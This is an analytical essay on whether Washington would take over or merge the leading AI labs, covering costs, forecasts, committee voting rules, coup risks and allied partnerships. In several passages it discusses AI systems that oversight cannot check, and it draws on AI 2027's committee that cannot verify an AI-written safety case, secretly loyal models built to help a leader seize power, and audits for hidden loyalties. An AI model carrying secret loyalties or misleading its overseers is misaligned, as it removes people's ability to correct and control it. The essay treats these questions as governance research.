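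Rival firms may invite the state in because they would rather join the winner than lose to it. They need the government because antitrust law stands in the way of a merger among the leaders, and because a chief executive who distrusts the winner may accept an official as referee. One workshop participant cited OpenAI's "merge and assist" promise, under which it would stop competing with a safety-minded project close to AGI and help it instead. But a firm won't give up its independence until it believes it has lost, and labs a month or two apart have little reason to believe that. Two participants thought the companies' rivalries would make a joint project hard to run even if they agreed to one.

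### What keeps the company in charge

The argument that a state takeover would slow the leading lab protects its executives only as long as officials want speed. The President in *AI 2027* accepts this argument when he is worried about China. After a serious accident, officials might want the lab to slow down, and the argument would no longer deter them.

One workshop participant thought that nationalization might backfire because staff could resign. A military project might also have to exclude foreign nationals, who make up a substantial part of the leading labs' staff, even if they had no objection to it. Losing staff matters less as AI takes over research, so this constraint is strongest in the early years, when officials are least likely to attempt a takeover.

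Officials also depend on what company staff know. AI experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) see the labs as holding the most power and expertise, and feared that the labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Four workshop participants said that the government's own laboratories are far behind in computing power and especially talent. Washington is therefore unlikely to build a competitor from nothing, but it also has a reason to take over a lab whose staff already know how. Executives are protected when the government needs their company's experts, but if it also depends on the company's product, it has a reason to overrule them.

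The courts are a serious obstacle to outright seizure. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A lab could cite that case against a president who acted without Congress. The case would help much less against pressure through contracts, and not at all if the company's directors had agreed to cooperate.

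### What a leading lab would cost

In late September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Investors may not agree to that valuation, but it is reasonable to use for a rough calculation. The budget figures in the table are rounded totals for fiscal 2025.

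| Purchase | Cost at $1.4 trillion | Federal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent stake | $70 billion | Nearly three years of NASA's budget, at $25 billion a year |
| Just over half the shares | $700 billion | More than three quarters of a year's defense spending, about $900 billion |
| The whole company | $1.4 trillion | A fifth of all federal spending, about $7 trillion |

Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price. A 30 percent premium would add $420 billion and bring the total to $1.82 trillion. But the Treasury would own the shares, which would offset some of the cost if the company kept its value under public ownership.

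The middle row is the worst bargain, because OpenAI's foundation would still appoint the directors.

Buying shares is also a poor way for a government to get more capable AI, since the money goes to existing investors and adds no chips. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of national output in their peak years. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $150 billion a year, so buying OpenAI would take more than nine years of spending at the peak rate. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a project spending a similar share on computing and also consolidating private chips could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is 2,000 times the size at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. The estimate assumes ample investment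 and political support.

Price therefore does much to deter a government from buying a lab but little to deter it from directing one. One workshop participant observed that a consortium might need only coordination, not government money. Price would also stop being an obstacle if the companies failed. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes turning the two firms into national laboratories under democratic control if investors decide that they are worth nothing. The US government has taken over failing businesses before, including the railroads that became Conrail. No scenario in the table has a takeover triggered by financial failure, perhaps because a lab about to build superintelligence is unlikely to be short of investors.

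### Acting early or acting late

A government that tries to take control of a lab early will have little evidence to offer when judges, members of Congress and voters ask why it needs control of a company whose models have hurt nobody. It may also choose a lab that soon falls behind. An accident or an alarming test could later provide the evidence, but by then the lab may no longer need most of its staff, government agencies may rely on its models, and officials may be asking those models for advice on how to supervise them.

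Four workshop participants thought AI able to speed up research tenfold might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a project ready. Three expected the government to acquire such a system only after a company had built it. The steel case took eight weeks, and at ten times the normal pace a lab would do about a year and a half of ordinary research in that time. A court could rule on one model when the lab was already two models ahead.

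Delay makes it harder for the government to intervene effectively, but evidence that emerges in the meantime increases its political power to do so. A shock could persuade Congress to spend more on AI than private industry does, and could make it politically impossible for a company to refuse cooperation. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a consensus gradually, which would give the government time to prepare. In Kastner's story, the chief executive acts before that consensus forms because he can see what is coming.

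Officials can ease this problem by building the means to intervene before they decide whether to use them. Barnett and Scher want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Countries could build it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They concede that someone might abuse it for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and enforcement by several countries would reduce that risk.

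Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the staff of a government project report capabilities while they are still well below the level that would justify a pause, so that leaders have time to respond. She bases this on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time that critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Private labs could report in the same way, which would give officials earlier evidence without a takeover.

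### The MIRI team's two American paths

Barnett and Scher distinguish a "US National Project" from "Light-Touch" government by who is in charge of AI development. In a National Project, officials take increasingly direct control, for example by merging the labs or backing one of them. They race to build superintelligence and try to keep advanced AI from rival states and terrorists. Under Light-Touch, chief executives or boards stay in charge, even if the government imposes security rules, buys military systems and regulates competition between labs. Light-Touch therefore includes much of what others call soft nationalization.

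Barnett and Scher consider Light-Touch close to the present situation, so the country needs no new decision to reach it. They expect this scenario to end as AI becomes important to military and economic power, particularly once private models can help create new weapons of mass destruction. The government would begin by helping with security, funding computing infrastructure and applying export controls, and might later start a national project or a softer version of one. A partnership meant to preserve America's lead could turn into full government control if officials decided they wanted a decisive advantage over every other country.

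Much of the path between company control and state takeover is left as research questions. These include which capabilities the government will insist on controlling alone, how much lead it would gain by pooling the country's chips, whether company leaders and employees want the government more involved, and how the speed of government projects compares with that of private ones. A low estimate of the gain from pooling, for example, would remove the best argument for a merger to compete with China.

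Barnett and Scher find it hard to imagine a scenario in which the government doesn't become more involved. The scenarios in which the company keeps control partly support this view, since those outcomes depend on secrecy, blackmail or an undetected plot. But greater government involvement can stop well short of command, as it did in 2026, and their argument doesn't show that it must go further.

They endorse neither path and rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. A national project would reduce misuse by keeping the technology in fewer hands, but they think it would raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They want AI development to stop, and a national project would make that easier because the government would have fewer developers to halt.

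### Forecasts of a takeover

In the most detailed forecast, from the institute's workshop, participants assumed that by the end of 2035 an American developer builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. They then estimated the probability "that this system is built and acquired via a USG-led project". The forecast counted only cases in which the US government (USG) decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. The average answer was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval from 11 to 61. The policy experts gave 40 percent and the professional forecasters 28.

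Participants considered coercion unlikely. They gave a 14 percent probability to a consortium under government leadership, 9 percent to a single private contractor, 4 percent to a government laboratory, 4 percent to nationalization of a company partway through the work, and 3 percent to legal compulsion. The consortium, the contractor and legal compulsion make up about three quarters of the combined 34 percent. All three could leave private labs in place, though officials would have the final say.

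The organizers also showed participants data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of past AI developments, and a model that weighted all five categories equally gave 59 percent. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, mostly by small amounts. These precedents support very different forecasts, depending on whether superintelligence is more like the atomic bomb or earlier AI.

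Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers a shorter period, before 2029, and includes AI projects as well as companies. In autumn 2025, the estimate was 20 percent from 82 forecasters. By June 2026 it was 23 percent from 111 forecasters, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. On the same list, the estimate for an American agreement with China to limit frontier AI before 2029, the route in *AI 2040*, was 9 percent.

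Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, bet real money on whether the government will take "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) reports a price implying a 37 percent probability on March 18, and Octagon AI shows 40 percent in June. Neither gives the number of traders. Kalshi's question runs a year longer than Metaculus', but if the yearly risk is constant, the extra year would raise Metaculus' 23 percent only to about 31 percent. The rest of the gap must come from the wording or from who is answering. Both questions would also count the takeover of a minor startup, so the probability for a leading lab should be lower.

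Forecasters have been more doubtful that the government will gain formal powers over AI or that AGI will come from a government project. In August 2025, 72 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that the US government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 (Metaculus, *Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025). The export order of June 2026 stopped two models without any such power. In October 2024, 90 forecasters also gave a 10 percent chance that the research group that first develops AGI will be part of a government project (Metaculus, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 2021).

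By July 2026, 91 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of February 19, 2028 for the launch, "if ever", of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project to develop AGI. That is close to Aschenbrenner's date, but a government could launch such a project and still leave the private labs under their own executives.

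## Who holds a seat under each outcome, and who can stop them

A forecast that Washington will take control of a lab leaves open how many people would then make the lab's decisions, whether one president or a committee of twenty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an unfinished note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government. In that case, the lab's rules on appointments, votes and dismissals would work as a constitution for billions of people who had no part in writing them.

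| Case | Who decides | Who can remove them | Who else can block a decision | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | The President, security officials and the head of the Project | Voters or Congress for the President, who can dismiss most of the others | Congress, through money and confirmations | Lab boards and investors |
| *AI 2027*, enlarged committee | 10 to 20 executives and officials | Not stated for the executives | Nobody outside the committee, in practice | Congress, courts, allies, the public |
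| Omega Team | The chief executive and the team | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone else, including the company's other staff |
| Silicon Blackmail | The leaders of three companies | Their boards | Any of the three, by breaking ranks | Legislatures, in practice |
| Quiet takeover | One chief executive | Nobody, in practice | Nobody | Even the officials on the committee |
| *AI 2040*, capability ceiling | The American and Chinese leaders | Their own political systems | Either government | Most other countries |
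| OpenAI, 2026 | Its executives | The directors, whom the foundation appoints | The foundation's safety committee, for releases | Most outside investors |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its executives | The directors, most of whom the trust can elect | Officials, when export law applies | Most outside investors |

No circle in the table includes a judge or a member of Congress. The President is the only member the American public elects, and he is among those who decide in only three of the eight cases.

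### Seats that carry little power

A few members can hold most of the power on a large committee. When the companies merge in *AI 2027*, executives and officials who have thought less about superintelligence accept titles and powers that will matter little within months. For example, one executive might bargain for control of sales while another quietly takes charge of training the next model. They have equal votes, but the second can present the committee with a finished system and a deadline.

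OpenAI would have trouble quietly disbanding its four-member safety committee. According to Fortune (2025), regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can observe the meetings of the business's board, but he has no vote there. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has also joined its board. He should be harder to mislead about a model than a director without technical training. But Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the board of the business it is supposed to oversee.

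Even well-qualified committee members need someone to tell them what is going on. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds its first superintelligence, Safer-4, in April 2028. AIs have written most of the safety tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The committee's members keep their seats and votes, but they have no independent way to check whether Safer-4 is safe.

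### How many votes a president needs

*AI 2027* puts five to ten executives and five to ten officials on the enlarged committee. The only voting rule it gives is that the full committee must sign off on changes to the Spec. The calculation below, which is not part of the story, assumes that every member votes, that a motion needs more than half the votes, and that the President controls every official's vote, including his own.

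| Officials | Executives | Votes needed to pass | Executives the President needs | Executives he needs if everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 of 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 of 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 of 15 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 of 20 | 1 | 10 |

If five officials and five executives hold seats, the President has five votes and needs six, so he must win over one executive. With ten officials and five executives, he needs no executives and could lose two officials and still win. With five officials and ten executives, he must win over three executives.

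On a committee of ten executives and five officials, the executives can pass any motion if they vote together. If the two sides have equal numbers, each can block the other, because a tie defeats a motion. A committee that looks like joint control could therefore amount to state absorption or company retention, depending only on how many seats each side gets. The power to add seats may matter more than holding one. If a committee had five executives and five officials, a president who raised the number of officials to ten would no longer need anyone else's agreement.

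The President's bloc would probably stay more united than the executives' bloc because he can dismiss most officials. The executives come from OpenBrain and the rivals it has just beaten, and the rivals' leaders distrust OpenBrain's safety record. A president looking for three votes among ten could offer one of those leaders a division to run.

If full sign-off means everyone must agree, it restrains the President but also lets any single member block the rest. Suppose each other member independently has a 95 percent chance of supporting a useful correction to the Spec. On a committee of ten, the sponsor would persuade all nine colleagues about 63 percent of the time (0.95 to the ninth power). On a committee of twenty, the chance of persuading all nineteen falls to about 38 percent.

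Unanimity also protects whatever is already in the Spec. OpenBrain's Spec originally seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command, so if the rule had come first, any executive could have blocked a change. In *AI 2027*, the committee changes the chain of command when it sets up the new process. A project leader's orders then override those of other people in the project, and orders the committee has formally approved override those of any individual leader.

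The scenario doesn't specify how many members must approve an order. If a majority is enough, a president with ten of the fifteen votes could order the AIs to do anything the Spec allows, though he couldn't change the Spec itself. The wording of the Spec would then protect the other members much more than their votes would.

Requiring a unanimous vote to stop could be disastrous. The original committee of ten votes 6 to 4 against Agent-4, which would have kept running if slowing down had required all ten. A better rule might let a few members order a pause and require much wider agreement to restart. Members could abuse this by blocking the project until they got what they wanted, so the pause would need a time limit or a quick review by someone outside the dispute.

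### Presidents, chief executives and coups

These rules are designed for members who want to win votes, but some might prefer to make votes irrelevant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, describes three ways AI could help one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Heads of state and company leaders are not equally able to use each one.

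A head of state or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He would then not have to worry about whether his forces would go along with a coup. Until now, anyone planning one has needed the cooperation of many people. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and the legislators voted against his decree within hours. In Peru in 1992, by contrast, the army supported President Fujimori when he closed Congress, and he stayed in office for another eight years.

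The leaders of an AI project have no army, but they control how the project trains its systems. They could secretly make the systems loyal to themselves before governments and armies start to rely on them, as the chief executive does in Kastner's scenario. Senior people in a company or a government could also use exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

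It is hard to say in general whether a president or a chief executive is more dangerous. A president begins with legal authority over the armed forces and can give many of his orders openly. A chief executive has to persuade the government to adopt his systems and get them past its tests. While the lab and the state are separate, neither leader commands both the people who train the AI and the forces that use it. State absorption removes this protection by giving the president command of both. Company retention can also remove it if the government buys all its military AI from one firm and cannot check what it is buying.

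Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A government that has merged the leading labs can still audit its models, but the merged lab is its only leading domestic supplier.

On LessWrong, a reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* worried that leaders would use the danger of a coup as a reason to put their allies in charge of the labs, and that they might even speed up the race with China to make sure any coup favored their side. Another reader replied that only one small group can win such a contest, and any one person is very unlikely to be in it. This gives most powerful people a good reason to prefer rules that bind all of them, but it is least persuasive to a sitting president or the head of the leading lab,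 who have the best chances of winning.

### Whether a president is the safer choice

Aschenbrenner argues for state command because he thinks a weapon this powerful belongs under an elected leader and an established chain of command. His point about elections is partly persuasive, since a president faces voters, impeachment and a two-term limit, while the founders who hold Anthropic's special share face none of these. But events in the scenarios move faster than elections. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives seven months before a presidential election, and by election day it has negotiated a treaty and begun to run much of the economy. Voters also can't punish a misuse of AI that they don't know about.

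Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal checks for a government project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more autonomy. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not be assessing their own work. A researcher who objected to a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and someone would have to resolve the dispute rather than just file a report.

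If a president needed the consent of a board of technical experts for the most important decisions, state command would be much less dangerous. The board's main weakness is that a president might be able to dismiss its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. If a president can replace the experts whenever they refuse consent, the board can bind only presidents who choose to respect it. The board also would not directly represent the public, though Congress could at least demand reports from it.

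### One project or several

Supporters of state command often want to merge the labs as well, but this is a separate choice. A president could command several competing labs, and a company could absorb all its rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that it is very unclear whether one project or several would be better, but tentatively argues against centralizing because a single project would concentrate power. Centralizing here means that only one project does the main training of new models, so several labs under strict licensing would still count as several projects.

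A merger would end the race between Western labs. Its effect on the race with China is less certain, according to Forethought. The United States might go faster by pooling its chips or slower because of the reorganization, and China might speed up in response. Regulation could also reduce racing among separate labs, and competition can improve safety if the labs want to outdo each other's standards.

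Security is the strongest argument for having one project. Suppose three labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their model weights to foreign spies in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). If there were only one project, with the same risk as each lab, the chance would be 20 percent, and fewer people would know the secrets.

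However, the merged project wouldn't have the same risk as one of the old labs. It might have as many staff and buildings as all three together, and foreign intelligence services would concentrate on it because it held the country's best work. In this example, the merger makes theft less likely unless the extra attention and size more than double the risk. They might, but it seems more likely that one heavily guarded project would be safer than three ordinary companies. The comparison becomes much closer if the government also guards the three labs, which it can do without merging them.

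Critics of the essay make a similar argument about misaligned AI. Every lab that builds AGI might lose control of it, so having fewer labs should lower the risk. The reduction is smaller than it first appears, because a single project that trains a new model every month also takes the risk many times, and labs that use the same methods are likely to make the same mistakes. Still, someone who thinks AI is much more likely than a person to seize power has good reason to tolerate some concentration of human power in return for a slower, more careful project, though this reason is weak for someone who thinks AI will probably be easy to align.

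*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that several developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. But having several labs also provides a check that a committee could not easily replace. An engineer who objects to what one lab is doing can resign and work for another, whereas someone who leaves a single project has nowhere comparable to go. Outsiders can also use one lab's AI to examine another's, as the rival chief executives try to do in Kastner's story. With a single project, they would have to examine the AI with tools from the same source.

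### Shares for the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, while investors from around the world buy shares. He also wants stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation, plus international agreements where countries can reach them. He accepts that the model is very imperfect but argues that it is more practical than a Manhattan Project or an international laboratory, especially if AGI comes soon, because stock markets and company law already exist.

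Under this model, foreigners who own shares in an American company have a reason to hope it succeeds. A pension fund in Indonesia that owned part of the leading lab would lose money if a hostile state bombed the lab's data centers. If enough people in different countries owned shares, fewer governments would want to sabotage the lab. Katzke and Futerman see sabotage as one of the main dangers of a national race. Foreigners would have no such stake in a national project unless its government decided to share the gains.

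Ownership does much less to spread control. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy Anthropic shares after its offering in November 2026, but the founders' special share still carried 50.1 percent of the general vote. Bostrom's call for stronger governance would have to include changing arrangements like this one. Equal votes for every share would not help ordinary people much either. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early 2028. If eight billion people owned it equally, each would have $1,250 in shares and one eight-billionth of the vote, but most people would own none because they have no savings to invest.

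A supporter of company control could argue that most people would have no say in a government project either, and might receive nothing from it. This is fair for people outside the United States. Americans would lose some say, since they can vote for a president but can't vote out a company's majority shareholders.

Investors would also depend on the host government to keep its promises. The Constitution requires the federal government to pay compensation when it takes private property, but officials can make shares much less valuable without taking them. The export order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers almost immediately. Foreign investors might still own shares in a company whose products they could no longer use. Their best protection would be the large number of American shareholders, who would suffer the same losses and could complain to Congress.

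### A partnership with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a public-private partnership led by the United States and its allies. He argues that it could be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than very large projects run by technology companies or single nations, and harder to misuse. The countries would first agree on a pilot project and expand it gradually if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce AI chips would give countries a reason to join.

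Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost every company, which is part of the argument for a partnership. He estimated that by 2030 a leading training run might use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This is a weaker reason for a partnership than it was in 2024, since Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power.

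The evidence for his claim about security is mixed. In 2024 no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, or the higher levels meant to stop foreign states. Governments could help a joint project do better, but every additional country brings its own officials, contractors and vetting system. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union some of the most important secrets of the atomic bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British mission.

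An alliance would make misuse harder if the allies had the power to block it. If all the chips and weights are in the United States, an American president who wants to use the AI against his opponents can ignore protests from a British or Japanese representative who only attends meetings. The allies would have much more power if some of the essential data centers were on their territory, or if the chips stopped working without their consent. *AI 2040* gives Washington and Beijing this kind of control over each other. Washington might accept such terms from China out of fear, but it would have less reason to offer them to allies that have no comparable AI project.

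The partnership would also be less peaceful than its name suggests if China regarded it as an alliance to defeat China. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last, when the partnership could already be far ahead. He also says the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. A partnership that takes ten years to build would offer little protection if superintelligence arrived in 2028, although a small pilot project could start sooner.

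### The power of people without seats

People outside the group that makes a decision can sometimes stop it. Congress has more financial power over a government project than over a private lab, because the project needs public money and a successful company doesn't. If Congress approves the money one year at a time, it can ask questions each year and refuse further funding. If it appropriated several trillion dollars at once, it would give up most of that power at the start.

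Courts could review the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 because a company with expensive lawyers knew it had been harmed. Once a lab belongs to the state, no separate company remains to bring a case. Private citizens would struggle to challenge a secret project because they couldn't prove it had affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance program for much the same reason, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

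Allies may have more power over the supply of chips than over the lab. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies in the world, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Netherlands could therefore delay the next generation of American AI hardware without a vote on any committee. This threat would be most useful years before a crisis. It would be nearly useless during one, because the Netherlands could not switch off chips the lab already had.

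The public can vote, protest or refuse to buy the product, but these methods work only while the people in charge still need something from the public. Reversibility may therefore matter more than the number of seats. In their introduction to *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox say that power is irreversibly concentrated in the *AI 2027* ending where humanity survives. *AI 2027* itself allows that the committee holding this power might give it back. The AI Futures Project later called the committee's extreme concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the story. Rodriguez and Cox stress that the project's newer plan tries to keep the whole process reversible.

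In March 2028, the committee members in *AI 2027* briefly discuss whether the Spec should balance the interests of all humans, the interests of Americans only, or the members' own differing views, weighted equally. They also ask whether they need safeguards against becoming too power-hungry themselves. They mostly avoid answering because they have more urgent things to do, and superintelligence arrives the following month.
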